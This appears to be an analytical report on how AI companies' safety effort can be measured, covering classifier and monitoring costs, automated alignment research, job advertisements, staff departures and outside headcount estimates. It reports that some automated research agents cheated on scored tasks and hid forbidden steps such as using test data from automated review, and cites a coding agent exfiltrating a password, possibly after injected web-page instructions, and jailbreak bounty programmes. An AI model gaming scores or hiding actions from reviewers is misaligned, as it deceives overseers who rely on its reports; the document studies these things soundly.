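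Google DeepMind got similar savings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* warns that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one being protected could double the cost of running it. Google DeepMind's researchers used a probe for the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In tests, this combination made slightly fewer errors than Gemini alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. If using Gemini alone would double the running cost, the combination would add about 2%.

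The estimate of 2% is rough, because the test covered only cyber misuse, looked at users' prompts but not the model's answers, and had wide margins of error. But OpenAI has adopted the same general design. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's systems use a light filter to pick out dangerous topics, then send only those to a classifier that uses more compute.

The overhead also depends on the model the classifier protects. A classifier that adds 1% to the cost of running a large model would add about 5% for a model that costs a fifth as much to run, if it did the same amount of checking. If a company moves its customers to smaller models, the share of its compute that goes to safeguards could therefore rise without any new protection.

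### What the overheads could mean in dollars

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. As a rough illustration, assume that it used a third of this, or about $3 billion, to answer users' requests, and that this sum includes the cost of running classifiers on all of those requests.

| Assumed overhead | Cost of the classifiers over six months | Share of the $8.95 billion |
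| --- | --- | --- |
| 23.7%, as in the 2025 system | $575 million | 6.4% |
| 1%, as in the 2026 system | $30 million | 0.3% |

The lower figure is probably closer to what Anthropic spends on blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it may also run classifiers for other kinds of misuse. The cost would be lower if some traffic doesn't go through the classifiers.

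If one employee costs $1 million a year (an invented figure), $575 million would pay for 1,150 people for six months, and $30 million would pay for 60. Making the classifiers cheaper may therefore have saved Anthropic more money than all its alignment staff cost.

The same arithmetic shows why OpenAI's change of wording in 2024 matters. If a company uses half its compute to answer customers, and safeguards add 1% to that half, the safeguards take about 0.5% of all compute. That is as much as the 2023 pledge promised on its smallest reading. If "safety efforts" include running classifiers, the company could keep its promise without running any alignment experiments.

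### The cost of monitoring agents

AI companies also pay for models to monitor their internal agents, as OpenAI does with its coding agents. Monitoring increases with the amount of work the agents do, so its cost can grow quickly even if the number of customers stays the same.

This spending serves both alignment and safeguards. For example, a monitor might detect that a coding agent has copied a password to an outside server. The agent may have done this on its own, which would be an alignment problem, or it may have followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, which would be misuse. The monitor processes the same transcript in both cases, so there is no natural way to divide its cost between alignment and safeguards.

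Safeguards and alignment research can also use the same technology. Sharma and colleagues point out that their classifiers could be adapted to threats from misaligned models if developers rewrote the rules used to generate the training examples. A company could therefore pay for the system from its safeguards budget and later use it mostly for alignment.

The savings from probes may not carry over fully to agents. Coding sessions can be extremely long, and Google DeepMind's probes were weaker on long prompts. Training them on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. A model that is trying to hide something may also be harder to catch than a customer who openly asks for help with an attack. If so, companies would have to send more of the agents' work to an expensive monitor.

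### Payments to people outside the companies

Some safety money goes to people who aren't counted as staff. In tests of its first classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field. It invited 405 people to take part through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Each person's payment depended on how many of ten forbidden questions they got the model to answer.

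The hours participants spent on the attacks are a better measure of the effort than the top prize. Sharma and colleagues estimate about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. At 2,000 hours a year, 4,700 hours is more than two person-years of safeguards work. The 1,700 hours of attacks on the newer system add almost one more. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of the newer system. Anthropic's headcount includes neither the participants nor the institutes' staff.

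Companies also pay outside researchers for alignment work. For its study of automated researchers, published in August 2026, Anthropic paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for making models behave better. They produced 30 proposals and could spend up to eight hours on each, so their pay came to at most $36,000. Such payments, like grants to universities and independent researchers, increase the amount of safety research a company funds without adding anyone to its safety teams.

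These sums are far smaller than the companies' compute bills. The programme would have cost Anthropic about $6 million even if it had paid all 405 participants the full $15,000, which was unlikely.

### AI agents that do alignment research

Headcount becomes a weaker measure when AI agents do much of the research. Anthropic has been testing whether agents can do this work, first in a project it described in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, and then in the larger August study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks.

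For each fault, the researchers ran five agents in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, chose one to try and wrote a short paper describing it. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. A separate program scored the trained model on several public tests and rejected it if it had become worse at general tasks such as mathematics. The agents could see each other's scores and code, so they could build on each other's good ideas.

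The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not known about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers had human proposals for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method scored higher than those proposals on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans each had one attempt and never saw a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead came from luck in the scoring. The study is stronger evidence that agents can cheaply try many reasonable ideas than that they are better researchers.

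Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. About 150 half-hour training runs would take 75 chip-hours, which adds $225 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The total for one fault is about $1,200, which is what one human researcher earns in eight hours. This total leaves out the time of the people who built the system and the cost of scoring and monitoring.

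The agents could work up to 2,400 hours across all ten faults, more than one person works in a year. A headcount would include three authors, one of them at the University of California, Berkeley. If Anthropic had doubled the number of agents, the amount of research could have gone up a good deal while the headcount stayed at three, but the company would have needed more chips to run the agents and to train the models they were experimenting on. An outsider could therefore judge the size of such projects better from the compute Anthropic gives them than from a staff list.

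Chen and colleagues gave agents a human proposal to work from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so more human ideas would not necessarily have helped. On problems of this kind, a company might gain more from extra compute than from hiring another researcher to suggest methods.

A half-hour run on a single chip is enough for the agents' experiments on a model with 2 billion parameters, but each experiment on a production model takes much more compute. In another part of the study, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

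Compute is still an imperfect measure of alignment research, for the same reason as with safeguards. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than Anthropic's normal alignment training. If that result holds up, Anthropic could reach a similar score with much less compute, and a fall in alignment's share of compute would be a sign of better methods. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

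Safeguards work is also being automated. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to search for better designs for its misuse probes, and one of the designs it found beat the standard ones. Anthropic has run automated attacks on its own biological weapons classifiers. Headcount is therefore becoming a less informative measure of both safeguards and alignment work, and the ratio of safeguards staff to alignment staff could become misleading if one kind of work is automated faster than the other.

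People still have to check the work. A monitor based on Opus 4.8 examined 1,601 records of the agents' research and found cheating in 2.4% of them. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the test. A few hid forbidden steps, such as using test data, from the automated review. Most of these agents revealed what they were doing in their written reasoning, but future models may not.

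*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a problem that could arise even if the agents never try to sabotage the research. Many questions in alignment have no clear test of success and are hard for humans to judge, such as whether a collection of experiments shows that a new model is safe to use. The agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company could become confident in a model that is not aligned.

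Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults with established tests, so a method that didn't work got a low score. How far their result extends depends on how much alignment research can be scored this way. For research that can be, compute is probably the better measure of a company's effort. Other research may be limited by the number of experienced people who can find a mistake in a convincing argument, and a company that gave its agents ten times as many chips might only produce more research than those people could read.

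## Job advertisements and departures as evidence of team size

Outsiders often judge the size of a safety team by how many jobs it advertises or how many people have left it. Both measures concern people joining or leaving over a period, whereas team size is the number of people on the team on a given day. Estimating size from these measures also requires knowing how fast the team is growing, how many people it loses and how long it takes to hire, and the companies rarely disclose any of these.

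### How openings relate to size

The number of posts open at any time is roughly the number of people a team hires in a year multiplied by the time it takes to fill a post, in years. Yearly hires depend in turn on the team's size, its growth and the number of leavers it has to replace, so:

open posts ≈ team size × (growth rate + loss rate) × years to fill a post

The table applies this to two invented teams.

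| | Larger team | Smaller team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People at the start of the year | 100 | 40 |
| Growth over the year | 50% | 100% |
| Losses over the year | 10% | 10% |
| Hires needed | 60 | 44 |
| Time to fill a post | 3 months | 6 months |
| Posts open on an average day | 15 | 22 |

The smaller team advertises more posts because it is doubling in size and takes twice as long to hire, so ranking the two teams by their openings would put them in the wrong order.

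Estimating a team's size from its number of open posts is no more reliable. Fifteen open posts could mean a team of 100 with the larger team's growth, losses and hiring time; a team of 27 with the smaller team's; or a team of 300 that grows by 10% a year, loses 10% of its staff a year and fills posts in three months.

Outsiders know that Anthropic's total headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026. If a safety department there grew at the same rate, lost 10% of its staff and took three months to fill each post, 15 openings would indicate only about 33 people at the start of the year. But a department can grow much faster or slower than the company as a whole.

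Openings are more useful for comparing two departments of the same company, because some of the unknowns may cancel out. If safeguards has 20 open posts and alignment has 10, safeguards is twice as large, provided that both departments grow and lose people at the same rates and take equally long to fill a post. Hiring times are the most likely to differ, since experienced alignment researchers are scarce. If alignment posts take six months to fill and safeguards posts take three, the same openings imply 20 alignment hires a year and 80 safeguards hires, a ratio of four to one.

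### Advertisements that cover many hires

One advertisement can also cover many positions. In its advertisement for *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, online in January 2026, Anthropic seeks "software engineers" in the plural, sets no deadline and promises to review applications as they arrive. The job board would look the same whether Anthropic hired one person or a dozen through this advertisement.

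In early 2025, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team recruited for the whole team through two advertisements, one for research scientists and one for research engineers. It asked software engineers to apply through the second, including those who wanted to join the small group that maintains the team's research tools. The team planned to hire mostly engineers at first, then to draw on the same applications for the rest of the year.

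Those two advertisements may have been for many hires. The team had 30 to 50 members in August 2024, depending on who is counted. If it grew by 39% over the following year, as it had in 2023, and also replaced the 10% of members who left, it would have needed about 15 to 25 hires. The application form was due to stay open until at least the end of February, and the team did not expect to run another public round that year. A count of openings would therefore have found two in February and might have found none in June, even if the team was hiring in both months.

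The three companies' job openings are public, but a count of them depends on the day and on how each company labels its departments. Anthropic's safeguards openings are easy to find because they are labeled "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". OpenAI's are harder to separate because its safety systems openings include the dual-purpose job of head of preparedness.

The content of an advertisement can be better evidence than the number of advertisements. The Anthropic engineer's duties include building systems that detect abuse and pass cases to analysts for manual review, and reporting patterns of abuse to research teams so that they can make models more resistant during training. So people still reviewed some cases in early 2026, though the advertisement does not show how many people did this.

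### Google DeepMind's shortage of people

Rohin Shah wrote when he announced the 2025 hiring round that "by far our biggest resource bottleneck is people". None of the team's projects was short of compute, and he didn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. He estimated that increasing staff by a given percentage, up to 25%, would have about ten times the impact of increasing compute by the same percentage. By that estimate, adding one person to a team of 50 would help about as much as adding 20% more compute. He also warned that if a team grows too fast, adding another person can do harm.

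Shah was recruiting, and was partly answering applicants who might worry about getting enough compute, so he had a reason to play down any shortage of chips. His estimate is still informative because companies rarely discuss the trade-off between people and compute. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team had described the opposite situation a year earlier, saying they had trouble getting the compute the company had promised.

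It is less clear what kind of shortage he meant. Google may have funded too few posts, which would have left the team with few openings and a long list of work nobody was doing. Or the team may have found too few good applicants, in which case many openings would have stayed unfilled for months. Either way, the number of openings would reflect the hiring process more than the size of the team.

Some people also contribute to the team's research without answering a job advertisement. About ten team members did substantial mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised about 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. This outside group had at least as many people as the team itself, though it probably worked fewer hours.

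### What the pay ranges add

Anthropic has advertised for a safeguards engineer with at least five years' experience, preferably in detecting fraud, spam or abuse, at a base salary of $320,000 to $425,000. Some safeguards jobs therefore pay well, although Anthropic has offered enforcement analysts less than alignment researchers.

The average cost of a safeguards employee depends on the mix of jobs. If engineers earned the midpoint of the advertised range, $372,500, and analysts earned $200,000 (an invented figure), a payroll of $25 million would pay for about 87 people with half of them engineers, or about 107 with a fifth. Even if Anthropic published its safeguards payroll, outsiders would need to know this mix to work out the headcount.

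OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness attracted much more attention. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) gives a base salary of up to $555,000, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) gives $550,000. Both figures are above the top of the Anthropic range, but the OpenAI job is in senior management and the Anthropic job is in engineering, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI pays safety staff better or values preparedness more than safeguards. The salary is for one person with scarce skills and is consistent with a team of five or fifty.

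OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness shows that a job can be vacant for longer than it is advertised. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, and Sam Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro would fill it. But the company had been without a permanent head of preparedness since earlier in 2025, when Joaquin Quiñonero Candela moved to lead recruiting.

Scandinaro had been listed as a member of an AI safety team at Anthropic, so his move to OpenAI left the two companies' combined safety staff unchanged. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led alignment work there, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and had moved again, to Thinking Machines Lab, by February 2025. When companies recruit from one another, their advertisements and announcements can make the field appear to be growing even if the number of people in it stays the same.

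### Departures and denominators

The change in a team's size depends on arrivals as well as departures. If a team of 60 loses 12 people and gains 20 in a year, it grows to 68, even though news coverage of the departures alone would suggest that it had shrunk by a fifth.

Transfers within a company should be counted along with departures, but they are even harder to see. Two transfers at OpenAI each took one person off a safety team without anyone leaving the company. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, an earlier head of preparedness, in mid-2024, and Pavel Izmailov moved from the Superalignment team to research on reasoning.

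A departure therefore means little unless we know the size of the group the person left. The table lists the main departures from OpenAI and Anthropic with the best available figures for group size, most of which date from some months before or after the departure.

| Group | People who left | Size of the group | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's AGI safety staff, 2024 | About 14 | About 30 | 47% |
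| OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | 2 (both leaders) | About 25 | 8% |
| Anthropic's Safeguards Research, February 2026 | 1 (the leader) | 10, in 2025 | 10% |
| OpenAI's safety staff, dismissals around 1 October 2026 | 3 | About 200, in May 2026 | 1.5% |
| OpenAI's safety staff, David Robinson's resignation | 1 | About 200, in May 2026 | 0.5% |

Only the 2024 departures in the first row are numerous enough to say much about the size of a group.

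### OpenAI in 2024

The first row is Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that about 16 of the 30 remained. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

Other evidence roughly supports the estimate of 14 departures. Goldman names eight people who left, including Schulman, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, and says they followed Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two heads of the Superalignment team, which brings the number of named people to ten. Shah wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI's AGI safety team had probably been about as large as his own before people started to leave. His team had roughly 22 to 36 people at the start of 2024, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's figure of 30, though Shah may have seen that figure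 in the press.

The percentage is less certain than the fact that the loss was large, because Kokotajlo rounded both numbers and had left four months earlier. The loss would be 28% if the true figures were 25 and 18, and 60% if they were 35 and 14. He still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI who could have kept him informed, but he also thought the company was marginalising people like them, so he may have been inclined to count borderline cases as losses.

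His estimate covers only the members of the original group who remained in August 2024. It leaves out anyone OpenAI had hired in the meantime, so it doesn't measure the team's size at that date. If the company had recruited ten new AGI safety researchers that year, it would have had 26, a fall of 13% from the original 30. The 16 who remained are also not directly comparable with the 200 safety staff that Zico Kolter counted in May 2026, because Kolter's count covered a much wider category.

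OpenAI didn't give its own number. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

The departures probably shifted OpenAI's balance toward safeguards in the short run, because the people who left worked on alignment, while others kept working on the safety of current models. If 60 people were doing that safeguards work (an invented number), the ratio of safeguards staff to alignment staff would have gone from 2 to 1 to almost 4 to 1 without any new safeguards hires. The actual shift would have been smaller if some of the people who left did work that contributed to both. Goldman points out that some of the best methods for stopping current models from writing malware came from AGI safety researchers.

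Leike's resignation in May 2024 is the best-known of these departures. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever, who had announced his exit a few days earlier, instead said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

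Goldman and Kahn include no reply from OpenAI to Leike's criticism. They cite a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the Superalignment team into its broader research efforts, and Kokotajlo confirmed that some of the team's members had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

A month before Leike left, OpenAI reportedly fired Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Only Aschenbrenner's dismissal made the Superalignment team smaller, since Izmailov had already left it.

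### Departures in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. The true share was probably below the 10% in the table, because the team had been recruiting since 2025. He was also an unusual safeguards employee because he was a researcher who published papers.

Around the same time, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) includes her in a pattern of safety departures, although she objected to OpenAI's plan for advertising. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had warned about the race to build self-improving AI, but press reports describe him only as a researcher. People who leave a company over safety concerns may not have worked on a safety team, and lists of departures often mix the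 two groups.

The dismissals at OpenAI involved safety staff. On 1 October the company said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

A week later the three gave their own version in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak maintains that he tried to follow the company's policies on outside contacts during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI was still writing them. Balesni had shared material with people outside the company as part of an effort to agree on limits across the industry, and says he removed sensitive details first. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive whose inbox she was allowed to use for recruiting, and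 reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the reply, which also denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI gave no details of the breach, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

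OpenAI's immediate loss was three safety employees, regardless of who is right. The three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. If that fear makes others resign or deters applicants, the eventual loss will be larger than 1.5%.

Even these three people are hard to categorise, because two of them would be classified differently by team than by subject. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Korbak was on the safety team and that Wang and Balesni worked on alignment. But according to the letter, Korbak mainly studied whether people can keep track of what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning, which most researchers would call alignment work. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.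 These can address misuse as well as misalignment.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at about the time of the dismissals, is even harder to classify. He led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major models, oversaw those for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. This work is probably best classed as dual-purpose. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of the Safety Systems team, but WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke held that job from 2024 until he left in July 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* more plausibly describes Robinson as one of the team's leaders.

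In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. A spokesperson replied that the company paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Neither seems to have said how many people worked on the safety reports, which would be the most useful figure for calculating what share of the team his departure represented.

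Mint adds Robinson to a list of ten other prominent people who left OpenAI in 2026. Only three of the ten had an obvious connection to safety or ethics: Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Chloé Bakalar. The others include the chief operating, revenue and marketing officers, so departures at that level, at least, were not confined to safety staff.

### Who leaves without anyone noticing

Nearly everyone named above is a researcher or a senior manager. They have public reputations and large audiences, and some explain why they leave. Korbak, Wang and Balesni all posted regularly about AI safety before OpenAI fired them. An analyst who reviews flagged accounts, possibly for an outside firm, has little reason to announce a resignation, and few reporters would cover it.

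The resulting bias can be large enough that the evidence suggests the opposite of what happened. For example, a company with 60 alignment researchers and 300 account reviewers might lose 6 researchers and 90 reviewers in one year, while hiring 12 new researchers and replacing only 50 of the reviewers. The research team would have grown to 66 and the review team shrunk to 260, but newspapers might report five of the six researchers' departures and none of the reviewers'.

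| | Start of year | Left | Hired | End of year | Departures in the news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment researchers | 60 | 6 | 12 | 66 | 5 |
| Account reviewers | 300 | 90 | 50 | 260 | 0 |

The company's alignment team has grown by 10% and its account review team has shrunk by 13%, but a newspaper reader would conclude that it was losing its alignment researchers and keeping its safeguards staff.

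News of departures also exaggerates losses because companies rarely announce replacements below the top level. OpenAI did name successors for some heads of teams, such as Heidecke, who followed Lilian Weng, and Saachi Jain, who followed Heidecke. But many readers probably learned that Wang and Balesni worked at OpenAI only when it dismissed them. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, Wang had returned to OpenAI in 2025 after leading a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research.

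Outspoken employees are not a reliable sample of safety staff either. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. This is almost twice Kolter's figure for the company's entire safety staff, so many signers must have worked on something else unless that staff had nearly doubled since May.

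## Outside estimates of safety staff and why they disagree

Outside estimates of OpenAI's safety staff range from 15 to 650 people. The lower figure covers only full-time technical researchers, and the higher one has no published source. Estimates for Anthropic range from 40 to 265. Neither company has published its own figure.

### The Bloomberg count

In the broadest outside count, 373 people worked full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4% of staff. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published the count on 18 March 2026 (Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*).

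Olson first asked the companies for their numbers. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. According to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety work. That work included aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis.

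Glass.ai tried to err towards counting too many people rather than too few. It considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are paid for finding flaws and usually aren't employees. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack its first classifiers. If ten of them had mentioned this on LinkedIn and Glass.ai had counted them as Anthropic safety staff, they would make up 8% of its figure for the company.

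But the method also misses people. Some employees have no public profile or don't describe their work on it, and a content moderator at an outside firm would normally list that firm as their employer. Olson acknowledges that the count probably leaves out some relevant staff at each company.

The column gives a figure for only one company, 119 for Anthropic. Anthropic objected that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low. None of the three offered a better number, so their objection is hard to accept on its own.

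Other evidence supports them, though. Subtracting 119 from 373 leaves 254 people for the other three companies. Zico Kolter put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 in May 2026. Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team had about 90 people that August, and its AGI safety team had at least 30 in 2024. Those groups add up to 320 without counting anyone at xAI, so Glass.ai probably missed at least 66 people, unless the groups grew a lot after March.

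Adding the 66 would raise the number of safety staff to 439, or 4% of 11,000. The 11,000 may also be too low. Google DeepMind had about 4,000 employees, according to the column, and OpenAI about 4,500, according to a weaker source. Anthropic probably had about 3,200 in March, if it grew steadily between September 2025 and September 2026. That makes 11,700 without xAI. If the total with xAI were 13,000, the 439 would again be 3.4%. Olson's conclusion that safety staff are a small minority therefore doesn't depend on Glass.ai having found everyone, although a much wider definition of safety could change it.

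### McAleese's estimate of technical researchers

Stephen McAleese counted a much narrower group of staff in his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey of about 70 organisations. In September 2025 he estimated that Anthropic had 40 FTEs in technical AI safety research, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Those 85 FTEs were about 14% of the 604 he counted in the whole field.

McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and research output, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". For the large companies, he also used their research agendas. He included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

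A separate table of non-technical work, such as governance, lists 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind but has no entry for Anthropic. This is almost certainly an omission rather than an estimate of zero, because Anthropic has policy staff.

Several readers thought the company figures were too small. One was surprised by the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people by then. McAleese replied that he might have underestimated both companies because they had been growing quickly. He also acknowledged, as a weakness in his method, that many employees might work on safety only part of the time and could together add a lot of FTEs.

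A third reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than those in his 2022 version. The reader argued that if McAleese kept finding people who had already been in the field for years, he was probably still missing many, and the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. For the three companies, that would mean about 128 to 170 FTEs instead of 85.

McAleese had also changed his model, which weakens this argument. The old version assumed that an organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. The new one assumes that it had its current size from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in 2010. This raises the figures for past years even if McAleese found no additional staff. He had also added organisations, which suggests that the earlier list was incomplete but doesn't show that he undercounted staff at companies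 already on it.

### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time equivalent staff work on their safety research teams in its surveys for the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the *AI Safety Index*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have never given a number.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
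| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Described its teams, no number | Named seven subteams and projects, no number | Named eight, no number |
| Anthropic | Did not take part | Named four areas "and more", no number | Same |
| Google DeepMind | Did not take part | Apparently left blank | Apparently left blank |
| xAI | 4 | Apparently left blank | Did not take part |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Confidential | 20 to 30 | More than 10 |

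The answers from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, show how easily a change in which teams are counted can look like a staff cut. In December 2025 the company reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Seven months later it reported "10+" in a single "Safety Center", which works on jailbreak prevention, classifiers and similar protections. The second count may simply have left out the evaluation and post-training staff. It could even be larger than the first, since "10+" has no upper limit.

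The institute did not ask in this part of the survey how much money or compute the teams receive. OpenAI volunteered two sums in its 2026 response. One was a $2 million budget for outside research on AI and mental health, which is neither misuse prevention nor alignment research. The other was a commitment by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation to invest at least $1 billion within a year. AI resilience, which includes safety research, is a core focus of that spending, but OpenAI did not state how much of the money would go to it.

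The Future of Life Institute grades companies on matters such as risk assessments, governance and published research, so its grades don't measure staffing. A company could improve its grade without hiring anyone, for example by publishing a better whistleblowing policy. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, without knowing how many people work on safety there.

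### Lists of teams and papers

Shallow Review avoids guessing at staff numbers and lists teams by function instead. It names seven groups at Google DeepMind:

| Group | Main kind of work |
| --- | --- |
| Amplified oversight | Alignment |
| Interpretability | Mostly alignment |
| Engineering for automated alignment research | Alignment |
| Causal Incentives Working Group | Alignment |
| Loss of control | Alignment |
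| Frontier safety risk assessment | Dual-purpose |
| Mitigations | Safeguards |

The second column is a judgement based on the names and short descriptions. By this classification, five of the seven groups work mainly on alignment and one works mainly on safeguards. These counts don't show how many people do each kind of work, because Mitigations alone could have more people than several of the research groups combined. The directory also focuses on alignment research, so it may divide that work more finely than safeguards work.

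Paper counts are another substitute for staff numbers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them, or 12.5%, as safety and reliability research. The sample covers five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several American universities.

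The figures of 12.5% of papers and 3.4% of staff could both be right. Most employees of an AI company never write papers, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their work on capabilities secret. "Reliability" is also a broad category that could include a paper on making a model's answers more consistent, even if the researchers weren't thinking about misuse or misalignment.

### Numbers without a source

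The highest figures come from a machine-compiled wiki, which gives 650 safety staff for OpenAI and 265 for Anthropic. According to the wiki's notes, the first number is unverifiable and the second is an estimate with no published source. People who copy the numbers will probably leave out these notes, and without them 265 looks more like a count than "about 250" would.

Even a sourced number can change as people repeat it. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises Olson's column and calls the counting method undisclosed, although Olson names Glass.ai and explains what it did. The summary also includes staff numbers that aren't in the column's text, roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. Mentat writes that the xAI figure "has been reported" but doesn't say by whom. Both numbers could come from a chart published with the column or from another source.

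Mentat's figure of 200 for OpenAI therefore adds little to Kolter's testimony, and it may not have been part of Bloomberg's count. If Glass.ai did find 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, only about 50 were left for Google DeepMind, less than half the combined size of its responsibility and AGI safety teams.

Retelling can also change the kind of worker a number refers to. Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The blog Intelligibberish changed "people" to "researchers" in its title, *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight*. But Glass.ai's 373 included people who secure systems or look for bugs, many of whom are not researchers.

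### The estimates side by side

The table compares the outside estimates with the best figures from insiders.

| Source | Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Who is counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McAleese, technical | September 2025 | 15 | 40 | 30 | FTEs on full-time technical safety teams |
| McAleese, non-technical | September 2025 | 10 | No entry | 10 | FTEs in governance work |
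| Glass.ai, for Olson | March 2026 | Not stated | 119 | Not stated | Anyone who appears to work on safety |
| Mentat | 2026 | About 200 | None | None | Not stated |
| Machine-compiled wiki | Unclear | 650 | 265 | None | Not stated |
| Kolter (insider) | May 2026 | About 200 | None | None | Safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and others |
| Shah (insider) | August 2024 | None | None | 30 to 50 | AGI alignment and frontier safety |

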